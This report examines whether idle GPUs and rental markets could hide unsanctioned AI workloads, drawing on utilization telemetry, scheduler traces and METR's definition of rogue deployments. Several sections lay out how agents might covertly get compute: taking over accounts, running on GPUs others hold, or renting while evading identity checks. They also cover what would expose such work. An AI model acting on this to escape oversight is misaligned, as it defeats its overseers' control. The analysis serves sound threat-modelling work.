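# Idle GPUs and GPU rental markets as cover for unsanctioned AI workloads

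## What counts as spare GPU capacity, and what hiding in it would require

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the best known are Nvidia's, whose H100, H200 and B200 are successive models. At any given moment, many of the GPUs in data centres do little work, and customers can rent many others by the hour. Some people who study AI risk worry that an AI system running without permission could use this capacity without anyone missing it. Whether it could depends first on what "spare" means, and GPU operators use the word for several different quantities.

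### Clusters, schedulers and rental

GPUs sit in servers, or nodes, typically eight to a node, and network switches join the nodes into a cluster. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses six months of logs from a large cluster at the Chinese company Alibaba, covering 155,410 GPUs and the jobs of 81 internal departments. Each access switch there connects 32 to 64 nodes, or roughly 256 to 512 GPUs. A job that spreads over several switches gets less than the full bandwidth it would have under one.

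Users of such a cluster submit a job, stating how many GPUs, ordinary processors (CPUs) and how much memory it needs, and a program called the scheduler decides where to run it. Alibaba gives each department a quota that its requests cannot exceed. It also sells high-priority service, in which jobs keep their GPUs, and cheaper "spot" service, in which jobs may lose theirs whenever a high-priority job needs them.

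Cloud companies offer outsiders much the same choice. On-demand rental runs by the hour, while reserved rental commits the customer to a fixed term. Spot rental is cheap because the provider can take the GPU back. Some sellers are neoclouds, such as CoreWeave or Nebius, whose main business is renting out GPUs. A reserved GPU earns its provider money whether or not the customer uses it, so a provider can have sold all its capacity while much of it sits idle. Spot rental exists to sell hours that would otherwise go to waste, so where it works well, the most usable idle capacity is already rented.

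### Three meanings of "idle"

The simplest measure is the allocation rate, which *Kant* (2025), a paper on a scheduling system for large AI clusters, defines as the number of GPUs the scheduler has assigned to jobs divided by the number available. The rate doesn't measure how much those GPUs compute. In an example from *Kant*, a job holds eight GPUs while it waits for data to load, and all eight count as allocated even though they compute very little.

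SM utilization measures activity in a GPU's streaming multiprocessors, or SMs, the many small processing units inside the chip. An Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, has 108 of them. Nvidia's *Profiling*, the manual for its monitoring software, defines SM activity as the fraction of time in which at least one warp (a group of threads that run in step) was active on an SM, averaged over all the SMs. A program that occupies a fifth of the SMs all the time scores 20%, as does one that occupies all of them a fifth of the time. A warp counts as active even when it is only waiting for memory. Nvidia therefore considers a value of 80% or more necessary but not sufficient for effective use, and a value under 50% a likely sign of ineffective use.

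The same software offers a coarser counter, which records the time when any part of the chip's engines was active. A program that kept a single SM of an A100 busy all day would score 100% on that counter and less than 1% on SM activity, so readers need to know which counter produced a "GPU utilization" figure to interpret it.

Model FLOP utilization is the strictest of the three measures. It divides the arithmetic that a model usefully performs by the chip's theoretical maximum (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) show how far it can fall below the other readings. When a language model writes text, it adds one token (a word or part of a word) to each conversation at every step. The H100's matrix instruction works on blocks of 64 rows, so most rows are empty when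 few conversations are under way. At 32 conversations, the counter called SM utilization (here a measure of throughput, distinct from SM activity) read about 72%, though only half of each block held real data. With one to eight conversations, the reading overstated useful arithmetic by a factor of 8 to 64. Siavashi and colleagues add that this gap is not capacity that can be recovered, so a low model FLOP utilization does not show that a second program could use the difference.

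Suppose the scheduler has assigned 800 of a cluster's 1,000 GPUs, and those 800 average 30% SM utilization. Suppose also, for illustration, that they reach 10% model FLOP utilization.

| Measure | Capacity at work, in GPUs | Capacity idle, in GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation rate | 800 | 200 |
| SM utilization | 240 | 760 |
| Model FLOP utilization | 80 | 920 |

Someone could honestly cite the first row to show that the cluster is nearly full, or either of the other rows to show that it is mostly empty. The second row's total of 760 includes 200 GPUs that the scheduler could assign whole, but the other 560 is the combined unused processing capacity of GPUs that other people's jobs already hold. Those GPUs may have no free memory, because generative AI services often fill a GPU's memory while its processors sit idle, as Li and colleagues observe.

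Some of the 200 unassigned GPUs will be stranded, meaning that no waiting job can use them because they lack matching CPUs, other free GPUs on the same node or suitable network links. Users also keep headroom, which is capacity they reserve for peaks and failures and otherwise leave idle. Headroom counts as assigned or unassigned depending on whether the scheduler books it to a job.

Any measurement of idleness also needs a rule for how long a GPU must be quiet before it counts as idle. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026), which concerns academic computing, requires 30 minutes below 5% utilization. *ModelLess* (2026), on serving many rarely used models from shared GPUs, simulated a rule that releases a service's GPUs after 60 seconds without a request. Over a regular week, that rule freed 47.8% of the GPU-time, and a 30-second rule freed 52.6%. Under the 60-second rule,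 the median idle spell lasted 62 seconds, but spells longer than an hour made up 59% of the idle time. A borrower would have had plenty of hours to use, but would have had to vacate each GPU whenever the owner's traffic returned, about 99 times a day.

*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) collects utilization estimates from earlier work that range from 5% to 50%, an unsurprising spread given how many definitions are in use.

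### The worry, and two routes to a GPU

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps. METR judged that agents inside the leading developers could plausibly start a small rogue deployment at that time, though not a highly robust one. Agents need GPUs for every step they take, so a rogue deployment can last only as long as it has hardware, and capacity that nobody reclaims would be very useful to it.

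An unsanctioned workload is a computation that the hardware's owner or paying user has not approved. A rogue deployment is one kind, and ordinary crime provides others. In cryptojacking, intruders use someone else's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In LLMjacking, they use someone else's access to AI models to run queries at the victim's expense. Neither crime requires a rogue AI, but both show what happens when people try to use computing power that is not theirs.

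Agents could run an unsanctioned workload on idle capacity inside someone's cluster, perhaps that of the company that developed them, in two ways. They might submit a job under an account they have taken over. This would give them whole GPUs, but the scheduler would record the job and charge it against somebody's quota. Or they might run the workload on GPUs that a legitimate job already holds. This adds no entry to the scheduler's records, but the workload has to fit into whatever memory is left and could slow down the legitimate job, whose owner may be watching.

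The other route is to rent GPUs openly, as a customer, which takes few technical steps. Lambda, a cloud company, publishes instructions for running a large model: launch a node of B200s from a web console, connect to it, and start the server program. The tenant has to hide who it is, because the provider has approved a customer and a payment but has not knowingly approved a set of agents with no human behind them. It doesn't have to hide that the GPUs are busy, because the provider expects rented GPUs to be in use. The obstacles are money and know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which providers use to verify a customer's identity. Such a tenant needs a provider with a GPU available to rent, so low utilization in other people's clusters doesn't help it.

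### Three sizes of deployment

The capacity a hidden workload needs depends on its purpose. Three reference sizes cover the range: small (8 GPUs), medium (1,000 GPUs) and large (100,000 GPUs).

The small footprint is about the least that can run a leading open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters (the numbers that encode what it has learned) for anyone to download. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for any one token. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the official setup guide for the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, recommends eight GPUs, either H200s or one of several newer types. The current version of the model takes up about 893 gigabytes of memory. Eight H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, hold 1,128, which leaves about 235 for the conversations in progress. Eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes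 in total, so an idle node of that type cannot hold the model, as the rental company Spheron points out in its own guide.

Developers have released other large open models since DeepSeek's. Mistral, a French developer, released one with about one trillion parameters in October 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion, on 1 December, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). An unsanctioned workload could therefore use a capable model without anyone having to steal one. Agents that wanted to run copies of a developer's unreleased model would have to steal it, and might need more hardware per copy.

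Eight GPUs support a handful of agents at full speed. In a test in Nvidia's deployment guide *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, eight H200s running a recorded agent workload handled about four requests at a time, each producing about 52 tokens a second. Nvidia set a minimum of 50 tokens a second for that test, so the node could serve more agents at once if they ran more slowly. The guide lists the node's capacity for working context as roughly 3.1 million tokens, enough for about 48 conversations of 64,000 tokens each.

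With 1,000 GPUs, an operator could run 125 copies of the model and serve about 500 agents at full speed, or perhaps 6,000 slow ones. With 100,000 GPUs, the operator could run 12,500 copies and serve about 50,000 agents at full speed, or perhaps 600,000 slow ones. These are order-of-magnitude estimates for one model on one type of chip.

Copies of a model can run on 125 unconnected nodes in 125 different places, but a training job on 1,000 GPUs needs them linked, and would not fit under any one of Alibaba's access switches. The largest generative AI job in the company's logs used over 2,000 GPUs at once and consumed more than 800,000 GPU-hours. A medium footprint of 1,000 GPUs could supply that many GPU-hours in about 33 days, and a large one of 100,000 could do so in eight hours. The large footprint would be nearly two thirds of all the GPUs that Li and colleagues traced. They excluded the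 training of the very largest models from scratch because it typically happens on dedicated clusters, and 100,000 linked GPUs would be a cluster of that kind.

### Four tests for the evidence

Any claim that spare capacity offers cover has to pass four tests, and the answers may differ by route and by size.

Whether spare GPU capacity exists depends on how and when it is measured. The rental market went from glut in 2024 and 2025 to shortage by early 2026, so a figure that was right in one year can be misleading in the next.

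An outsider can use spare capacity only if the GPUs are of a suitable type, free at the same time, and free for long enough. Nvidia's guide allows 15 to 20 minutes just to load DeepSeek-V4-Pro onto H200s the first time. In the *ModelLess* simulation, idle spells under ten minutes made up 21% of the borrowable time, and a model that loads so slowly could not use them. On the rental route, a new customer must be able to get a machine at a price it can afford.

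A new tenant displaces someone when it takes a GPU that another user would have used at the going price. Taking a stranded GPU displaces nobody, but taking one that the next spot job would have used does, even if it was idle a minute earlier. Displacement makes concealment harder because people who cannot get a GPU tend to ask why, and enough of them will lengthen queues or raise prices.

In the 1,000-GPU cluster, a small workload fully using eight unassigned GPUs would raise the allocation rate from 80% to 80.8% and average SM utilization across the cluster from 24% to 24.8%. Neither change would stand out on a chart of cluster averages. On the node itself, however, the eight GPUs would go from idle to full load and stay there, which would be obvious to anyone who checked that node against the list of approved jobs.

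## Telemetry: how busy installed GPUs are

Telemetry is the data that monitoring software collects from running hardware, which for a GPU includes activity, memory use, data traffic and power. Telemetry published by companies, universities and a US national laboratory shows spare capacity in many places. Far less is public about the newest chips and the largest AI developers, and the common estimate that training servers work 80% of the time rests mostly on expert opinion.

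### Enterprise clusters in the cloud

The lowest figure comes from companies that rent servers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Many of them run their AI services on Kubernetes, an open-source system that assigns programs to a group of servers and can add servers when programs request more resources. Cast AI's *Kubernetes optimization report* (2026) puts average GPU utilization in such clusters at 5%, from readings that run to April 2026. The sample was tens of thousands of clusters according to the report, and 23,000 according to Knowles (2026), *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*. Utilization did not differ significantly among the three clouds. The same clusters also used little of their cheaper hardware, averaging 8% for ordinary processors and 20% for memory.

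GPUs sit idle between requests because companies usually give each AI model its own GPU, and requests to the model arrive in bursts. Cast AI describes one customer, the learning platform ALLEN Digital, that kept seven models on GPUs running around the clock to answer intermittent questions from students. ALLEN Digital cut its costs by more than 70% after it put several models on each GPU, moved to smaller servers and shifted half of the work to spot rental. In the sample, almost no GPUs are shared and only about 2% are spot rentals. Laurent Gil, Cast AI's co-founder, says companies also hoard GPUs because they fear they won't get them back.

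Cast AI sells software that automates such savings. In its press release, Cast AI (2026) calls the clusters "non-optimized", and Gil presents automation as the only rational response to rising prices. The readings come from running machines and not from a survey, so that interest doesn't make them wrong, but it does affect whose machines were measured. Cast AI took the readings before its customers switched on its automation, so the average leaves out companies that had already fixed the problem with its product. Companies that look for a cost-cutting tool probably waste more than most, although they may also watch their bills more closely.

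The metric is a bigger difficulty, because the report's main text doesn't say which counter produced the 5% and later uses "utilization" for something else. In one before-and-after example, a cluster starts at about 100% with one program per GPU and rises to 200% or 300% once programs share. An activity counter can't reach 300%, so this figure seems to compare the number of GPUs that programs requested with the number the cluster had.

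The main text also doesn't explain how the average treats clusters of different sizes. If every cluster counts equally, one with a single T4 (a small, older Nvidia chip) affects the average as much as one with a hundred H200s. The 5% therefore can't be converted into a number of idle H100s or H200s, the types that matter most for running a large model. The few details about those chips suggest heavier use. One organization reached 30% on its H100s and 49% on its H200s, and Cast AI cites a cluster of 136 H200s at 49% as an example of good practice. Even that cluster had unused processing capacity equal to about 69 GPUs, spread across chips that were already running programs.

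The 5% is good evidence that ordinary companies leave most of their rented GPU capacity idle. An intruder could exploit this idle capacity only on GPUs that the company already holds. Kubernetes adds servers based on the GPUs that programs request, not how much they use them, so an unapproved program that requested its own GPUs could well cause the cluster to rent more, and the charge would appear on the company's bill.

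### Research machines

Public research centres publish more about GPU use than companies do, and they usually name the counters they use to measure it. Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has 1,792 GPU nodes with four A100s each, or 7,168 GPUs. Cankur, Austin and colleagues took readings there every ten seconds from 1 March to 1 April 2025 for *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, and matched them to 75,703 jobs. They averaged the GPU_UTIL counter over each job's running time and all its GPUs.

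The median single-node job averaged 38%. Jobs on 33 to 512 GPUs had the highest averages, 47% to 48%, and the median fell to about 20% for the largest jobs. Cankur and colleagues suggest that GPUs in very large jobs spend more time waiting for each other.

These figures overstate how busy the machine was, for three reasons. First, GPU_UTIL is a coarse counter that a single busy SM can push to 100%. NVIDIA has used it to measure GPU waste but plans to move to a more precise counter. Second, the study dropped every job that averaged less than 1%, along with staff jobs and jobs shorter than three minutes. Third, it covers only GPUs that the scheduler had assigned, so empty nodes don't lower the average.

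*Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same machine, reports a mean GPU utilization of 71.77% across 118,276 jobs from July 2024. This figure is the average of each job's peak, so a job that ran at full load for ten seconds and then sat idle for an hour would count as 100%. Read that way, the two studies are consistent: most jobs on Perlmutter use their GPUs heavily at some point, but few sustain it. The earlier study also includes jobs whose GPU utilization stayed at zero, which made up about 14% of jobs but only 3% of the machine's node-hours.

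Perlmutter's allocation rule also leaves some GPUs idle. The scheduler gives every job whole nodes, so a user who needs one GPU receives four. Cankur and colleagues found that 12% of four-GPU jobs left three of the GPUs unused. Single-node jobs ran for about 55 minutes on average. If the jobs with three unused GPUs ran for about that long, those GPUs were idle for about 21,000 GPU-hours in total. That is equivalent to 28 GPUs sitting idle all month, though each idle period lasted only about an hour. Memory also goes unused. Of the jobs that specifically requested 80-gigabyte GPUs, 55% never used more than half of that memory.

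Perlmutter is an imperfect guide to GPU use at AI companies. About 44% of its jobs used only double-precision arithmetic, which is needed for scientific simulations but rarely for AI models.

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports a stricter measurement from a university cluster of 319 A100s, where SM utilization was recorded ten times a second over ten days in autumn 2024. The cluster ran 7,399 jobs in that time for 150 users in 12 departments. Half of the jobs averaged below 5% SM utilization, while the cluster as a whole averaged 29%.

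Both results hold because a count of jobs gives a one-minute job the same weight as a two-day job. About a quarter of the jobs finished within ten minutes. Only 10% of single-GPU jobs averaged more than 50% SM utilization, compared with a third of single-GPU jobs that ran for over eight hours. The 29% figure is therefore a better measure of the cluster than the 5% figure, which better describes what a typical user submits.

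Half of the same users' requests for a single GPU waited nearly two hours or longer, and half of their requests for several GPUs waited two days or longer. A cluster can be 71% idle by SM utilization and still have no free GPU, because each job holds its whole GPU until it ends. A hidden job that took whole GPUs from this cluster would have made the queue longer.

Jobs that ran for more than eight hours without once using their GPU accounted for 2.15% of reserved GPU-time. On a cluster of 319 GPUs, that is at most seven GPUs on average. These would be the most convenient GPUs for an intruder, since each one is idle for hours and the scheduler won't assign it to anyone else. But their number falls just short of the small footprint of eight, and they may be on different nodes.

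Two universities publish running totals for 2026. One is the University of Chicago, whose web dashboard, *Utilization*, gives a year-to-date allocation rate of 77.7%, excluding hours when hardware was down. The rate is 73.5% with those hours included. The scheduler had assigned 810,100 GPU-hours, leaving about 232,000 available but unassigned. According to the dashboard, these figures cover only allocation, because the university hasn't yet installed software to measure how busy the GPUs are.

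Boston University (2026) reports that researchers reserved 60% of capacity from July to September, or 49,437 GPU-hours, and used 54% of those hours, or 26,601, so about 32% of capacity was in use. The pool is tiny, since the totals imply fewer than 40 GPUs. The dashboard's summary gives no threshold for how busy a GPU must be for an hour to count as used.

### GPUs that a job holds but does not use

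A GPU may be in any of several conditions while a job holds it, and the differences matter to anyone who would like to borrow it. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded activity and power once a second on 756 GPUs at a university from 4 February to 7 March 2026. They sorted every second of GPU time into one of three states:

- In deep idle, no program is loaded on the GPU and its power falls to a baseline.
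- In execution-idle, a job has a program loaded on the GPU, but the program does next to nothing. Every available reading of computing and memory activity must stay below 5%, and data traffic below one gigabyte a second, for at least five seconds.
- In active execution, a program is loaded and at least one reading is above those limits.

Among jobs that lasted two hours or more, GPUs spent 61% of their assigned time in active execution, 24% in deep idle and 15% in execution-idle. Part of the deep idle time comes from jobs that begin with long preparations, such as downloading a large model, before they load anything onto the GPU. The 61% is not a utilization figure, since a GPU at 6% activity counts as active.

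The energy shares differ from the time shares. Active execution consumed 83% of the jobs' energy, execution-idle 10% and deep idle only 7%. On one L40S, a mid-range data-centre GPU, power stayed near 110 watts while a program was loaded but idle, and dropped to about 35 watts once the program ended. Lei and colleagues attribute the higher power to the chip keeping its clock speed high so that it can respond quickly when work resumes. Power didn't fall even when they left the program idle for 2,048 seconds, or about 34 minutes.

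Excluding deep idle, when no program is loaded, execution-idle made up about 19% of the time and 10.7% of the energy. Its share varied widely between kinds of work and was by far the highest in online serving, in which a model waits for live requests. To see whether commercial services behave similarly, Lei and colleagues also replayed public records of request times and lengths from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba's Qwen, using a small open model on L40S GPUs.

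| Workload | Execution-idle share of time | Execution-idle share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| University, online serving | 61% | 48% |
| University, training and batch inference | 12–13% | 6–7% |
| University, other jobs | 5% | 3% |
| Replay, Azure coding requests | 76% | 65% |
| Replay, OpenAI-derived chat requests | 72% | 52% |
| Replay, Azure chat requests | 29% | 17% |
| Replay, Qwen reasoning requests | 18% | 8% |
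| Replay, Qwen chat requests | 14% | 7% |

The replay rows aren't strictly comparable with the university rows, because they count every gap between requests, including those shorter than five seconds. They also cover only one model and one type of GPU. The order still shows that long reasoning requests keep a GPU occupied, while short coding requests let it go idle again almost immediately.

Execution-idle time would be hard for another workload to use. The median spell lasted nine seconds, 90% ended within 44 seconds, and somebody else's program occupies part of the memory during every spell. The longest 1% of spells, about 46,000 of them, each lasted around 14 minutes or more. They total over 10,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 14 GPUs running for the whole month, but a 14-minute spell is still too short for a first load of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. Deep-idle GPUs would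 be easier to use because their memory is empty. But most GPUs in this cluster are of modest types, and only the eight B200s could hold a model of that size on a single eight-GPU node, assuming they share one.

Power was a poor proxy for utilization in an experiment by Lei and colleagues, who concentrated coding requests on some of a group of eight GPUs and left the rest nearly unused. Energy use fell to 56% of its previous level, while SM utilization across the group hardly changed. The 95th-percentile response time rose by 80% when four GPUs carried the load and by 93% when two did. Anyone trying to detect hidden work from power readings has to allow for legitimate changes of this size.

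### Estimates for training and inference servers

Published figures for servers that train AI models are much higher, but the evidence for them is much thinner. In *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, a note for the data-centre advisory company Uptime Institute, Smolaks (2025) states that these servers run 80% of the time on average. While they run, even well-optimized models reach only 35% to 45% of the chips' theoretical performance. Multiplying the two gives an overall model FLOP utilization of 28% to 36%. Nvidia claims in its design documents that its systems run continuously at or near peak utilization when handling AI workloads. Smolaks calls this claim a half-truth at best.

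The missing 20% of the time has several causes. Teams need days or weeks to prepare a large training run, so clusters sit partly idle between projects. Hardware also fails. Smolaks cites a run at Meta on 16,384 GPUs that had 419 component failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Every few minutes, the GPUs also stop computing while the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model to restart from after a failure.

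Gaps between projects could give a borrower whole GPUs for days, if nobody else in the company wanted them. The short pauses within a run are much less useful. In a 16-GPU job that Sheinberg and colleagues examined, the GPUs sat idle for one second in every seven, apparently while they waited for data from each other, and the job steadily used half the available memory. A second program could in principle run during those idle seconds. But GPUs in a training run work in step, so a program that delayed one could delay the others, and the owner would have good reason to investigate.

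Smolaks also cites an estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that GPU servers do useful work 75% to 85% of the time and draw about 20% of their nameplate power (the manufacturer's stated maximum) while idle. The 80% in his note is the midpoint of that range, so the two figures may well come from the same source.

The laboratory has since explained where its number came from. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) model the country's data-centre electricity use, using an average workload for each type of server. They keep 80% for training servers, with 75% and 85% as the low and high cases. The figure is an informed assumption based on conversations with industry experts, and they write that there was "little-to-no measured data" to check it against.

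The idle-power figure is better supported because it comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. But some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power might reach 50% of the maximum in AI data centres, because operators adjust servers to respond faster. A hardware architect at a large chip company supported the original figure of 20%. The execution-idle measurements help explain the disagreement, since a GPU with a program loaded draws far more power than one without, and either could be called idle.

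Smith and colleagues have sharply lowered their estimate of how busy servers are when used for inference, the running of finished models. The laboratory's previous report, from 2024, assumed that these servers were 40% busy. Experts have since said that operators install enough equipment for peak demand, and much of it is little used the rest of the day. Smith and colleagues therefore now assume the same low utilization as for ordinary company servers, rising to only 20% by 2030. They again note that nobody has supplied data to confirm this assumption. If inference servers were instead 30% busy and drew 30% of their maximum power when idle, US data centres would use 782 terawatt-hours in 2030 rather than 649.

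The laboratory also assumes that by 2030 inference will account for about 80% of the power that AI servers draw, and training for 20%. Weighting the two utilization figures by those shares gives an average of about 32% for American AI servers. Operators would expect to need much of the remaining capacity every day at peak hours.

### Why 5% and 80% can both be true

The percentages in this table measure different things, and no two rows can be compared without adjustment.

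| Source | Hardware and dates | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast AI | Enterprise cloud clusters, to April 2026 | GPU utilization, counter not named in the main text | 5% on average; 49% in one cluster of 136 H200s |
| Cankur and colleagues | Perlmutter, March 2025 | Each job's average on the coarse counter | Median 38% on one node; about 20% for the largest jobs |
| Sencan and colleagues | Perlmutter, July 2024 | Each job's peak | 72% on average |
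| Sheinberg and colleagues | 319 university A100s, autumn 2024 | SM utilization | 29% for the cluster; below 5% for half of the jobs |
| University of Chicago | University cluster, 2026 to date | Allocation rate | 77.7% of available GPU-hours |
| Boston University | University cluster, July to September 2026 | Share of reserved hours in use | 54% |
| Lei and colleagues | 756 university GPUs, February to March 2026 | Share of job time above a low activity threshold | 61% |
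| Smolaks | Training servers, 2025 | Share of time in operation | 80% |
| Smolaks | Training servers while running, 2025 | Model FLOP utilization | 35–45% |
| Smith and colleagues | US AI servers, model published in 2026 | Assumed average workload | 80% for training; 20% for inference by 2030 |

Part of the gap between 5% and 80% comes from how utilization is defined. A training server that operates 80% of the time delivers only about 32% of its theoretical performance over the year, so either figure could be reported as its utilization. It is unclear which metric Cast AI uses, but it probably falls between these two.

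The rest of the gap comes from differences in workload. A training run keeps thousands of GPUs on a single task for weeks, and its owner loses money whenever they stop. A company that runs one model on one GPU to answer customer requests can leave that GPU idle for most of the day without anyone complaining. One business could easily run both workloads and truthfully report either high or low utilization.

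No frontier laboratory, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, appears to have published how busy its GPUs are across a whole cluster over a month, or how many are unassigned. Public figures tend to cover single training runs, as Meta's count of failures does. Smolaks notes that many organizations treat such data as proprietary, and that the few people who know how AI workloads behave over time are often far removed from the teams that run the buildings. Among large commercial operators, Alibaba has been unusually open with its logs. The big clouds and the neoclouds have published nothing similar about how heavily tenants use the GPUs they rent, and Cast AI's sample gives only a partial view from the tenants' side.

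The gap in the record matters because METR is concerned about agents inside the leading developers, and those agents would look first to their own company's GPUs. The available evidence suggests that such a company's training clusters are busy most of the time and its inference servers much less so. However, the claim about training rests on an untested assumption, and the claim about inference rests on university jobs, replayed requests and expert opinion.

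## Scheduler traces: whether idle GPUs can be used by anyone else

Utilization figures show how heavily GPUs are used, but not whether a second user could take one over. Scheduler logs are better evidence of that because they record what each job requested, which GPUs it received and how long it kept them. The most detailed public logs cover 14 million jobs from 2025 on the Alibaba cluster that Li and colleagues studied. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, an outside analysis of the same logs, reports that the cluster grew from 111,321 to 155,410 GPUs over the six months.

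### What Alibaba's GPUs do all day

Online inference, which answers live requests, makes up 54.6% of the workload. Offline inference, which runs a model over a batch of data while nobody waits for the answer, makes up 21.6%. Training accounts for 19.5% and developers' interactive sessions for 3.4%. Nearly all online inference, training and interactive sessions run at high priority, whereas 98.6% of offline inference runs as spot jobs.

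Departments request many more GPUs for training and online inference during the day than late at night. SM utilization in online inference also rises and falls with customers' requests, and in offline inference it drops sharply at weekends. Long training runs, however, keep their GPUs busy day and night.

The median SM utilization in online inference is only 6%, and it is about that low for both generative models and older kinds of neural network, such as those that recommend products. Generative models fill 94% of their GPUs' memory, which leaves too little for a second program. The older models use only 20% of the memory, but they mostly run on older or mid-range GPUs, which are poorly suited to running a large language model.

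Alibaba lets jobs share a GPU openly, but few users choose to. Li and colleagues explain that programs on the same GPU slow each other down, which a service that has to respond quickly can't tolerate. Even programs that don't use the GPU can slow the jobs that do. The median SM utilization of training jobs was 10% lower on servers where CPU-only jobs used more processor cores than the GPU jobs did. A hidden program on a GPU allocated to someone else would risk causing the same kind of slowdown.

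### Why a free GPU can be unusable

If a two-GPU job starts on an empty eight-GPU server, six GPUs remain free, but a job that needs the whole server can no longer run there. When many servers are partly full, a cluster can have hundreds of free GPUs and no room for an eight-GPU job. At Alibaba, only 30.8% of machines are big enough for such a job even when empty, although those machines hold 74.3% of the GPUs.

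A job running on a GPU also needs ordinary processor cores to fetch and prepare its data. One type of eight-GPU server at Alibaba has 192 of these cores. If running jobs have claimed 180 of them, only 12 are left, so a job that needs 16 cores per GPU can't use any of the server's idle GPUs.

Li and colleagues counted how many idle GPUs were unavailable to requests of various sizes:

| Request | Share of idle GPUs that could not serve it |
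|---|---|
| 1 GPU, 8 cores | 5% |
| 4 GPUs, 32 cores | 11% |
| 4 GPUs, 64 cores | 16% |
| 8 GPUs, 64 cores | 17% |
| 8 GPUs, 96 cores | 22% |
| 8 GPUs, 128 cores | 28% |

Servers with some GPUs already in use caused most of the loss for mid-sized requests, up to eight GPUs with 64 CPU cores, while a shortage of free cores caused most of it for the request with 128 cores. The losses were modest, since an eight-GPU job with 64 cores could still have used 83% of the idle GPUs. Running a trained model takes few cores (the median offline-inference task requests four per GPU), so neither problem would do much to stop someone from running one on eight GPUs.

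Network locality is a much bigger obstacle, but only for jobs that span many servers. GPUs that train one model together must keep combining their results. In Alibaba's benchmark, this exchange had 27% more bandwidth when all the GPUs sat under one access switch. Many users therefore insist on a single switch, which excludes free GPUs elsewhere. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues worked out how many large jobs the cluster could have started at once, with 12 cores per GPU:

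| GPU type | 128-GPU jobs, any switches | 128-GPU jobs, one switch each | 256-GPU jobs, any switches | 256-GPU jobs, one switch each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| L20 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| H20 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| XPU-A (not Nvidia) | 87 | 77 | 42 | 31 |
| All types, mixing allowed | 144 | 94 | 70 | 35 |

An eight-GPU job avoids the problem because it fits inside one server. A medium footprint of 1,000 GPUs would also avoid it if it ran 125 separate copies of a model, each on one server. A single training job on 1,000 GPUs would have to use the slower links between switches, but the free H20s had room for it, since they could hold 15 jobs of 256 GPUs, or 3,840 GPUs in total. A large footprint of 100,000 GPUs would not have fit, because only about 18,000 free GPUs met these conditions, even with all types mixed.

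For a hidden language model, the type of chip may matter more than any of this. At least 59% of Alibaba's GPUs come from makers other than Nvidia. The most common Nvidia type is the H20, at 16.9%, and Alibaba's version has 96 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them hold 768 gigabytes, which is too little for DeepSeek-V4-Pro because it needs about 893. Eight XPU-A chips hold twice as much as eight H20s, but Alibaba had to rewrite parts of the software before language models ran well on them. A smaller model would fit on many more machines.

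Headroom keeps GPUs out of use by others who could technically use them. Much of the GPU capacity that Alibaba's departments reserve sits idle at night. Li and colleagues found that the amount departments were willing to lend surged around midnight, to as much as 10,000 GPU-hours. If that figure is an hourly reading, as their chart suggests, about 10,000 GPUs were available to borrow at once.

### How Alibaba fills the gaps itself

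An outsider who wanted those GPUs would compete with Alibaba's own users, who borrow them through a system called SpotGPU. A department marks a job as "Standby" for a chosen period and receives a rebate. SpotGPU diverts the job's incoming requests and replaces its main program with a command that does nothing, which frees the GPUs and processors. The rest of the job's software stays in place so that the job can restart quickly. Spot jobs then run on the freed GPUs and, on average, use 90% of the GPU-hours that departments release this way.

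When the department wants its GPUs back, SpotGPU warns the spot job and gives it up to 60 seconds to save its work. Evictions take 13 seconds on average. Fewer than 5% overrun the limit, and SpotGPU forcibly ends those jobs.

High-priority jobs can also evict spot jobs from other GPUs. If a new high-priority job can't find free GPUs, the scheduler evicts the spot jobs that would lose the least work. It calculates each job's loss by multiplying its number of GPUs by the time since it last saved its progress. An eight-GPU job that saved 30 minutes ago would lose four GPU-hours, while a four-GPU job that saved ten minutes ago would lose about 0.7, so the scheduler would evict the four-GPU job first if four GPUs were enough.

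High-priority jobs alone held an average of 68% of the cluster's GPUs, and spot jobs raised this allocation rate to 93%. Both averages cover the whole cluster, including all 12 GPU types that Li and colleagues compare, not just the GPUs on standby. The increase varied widely by type. Spot jobs raised the rate from 43% to 90% on the XPU-A, from 55% to 87% on the H800 (a version of the H100 for China), and from 77% to 95% on the H20, but only from 70% to 81% on the A100.

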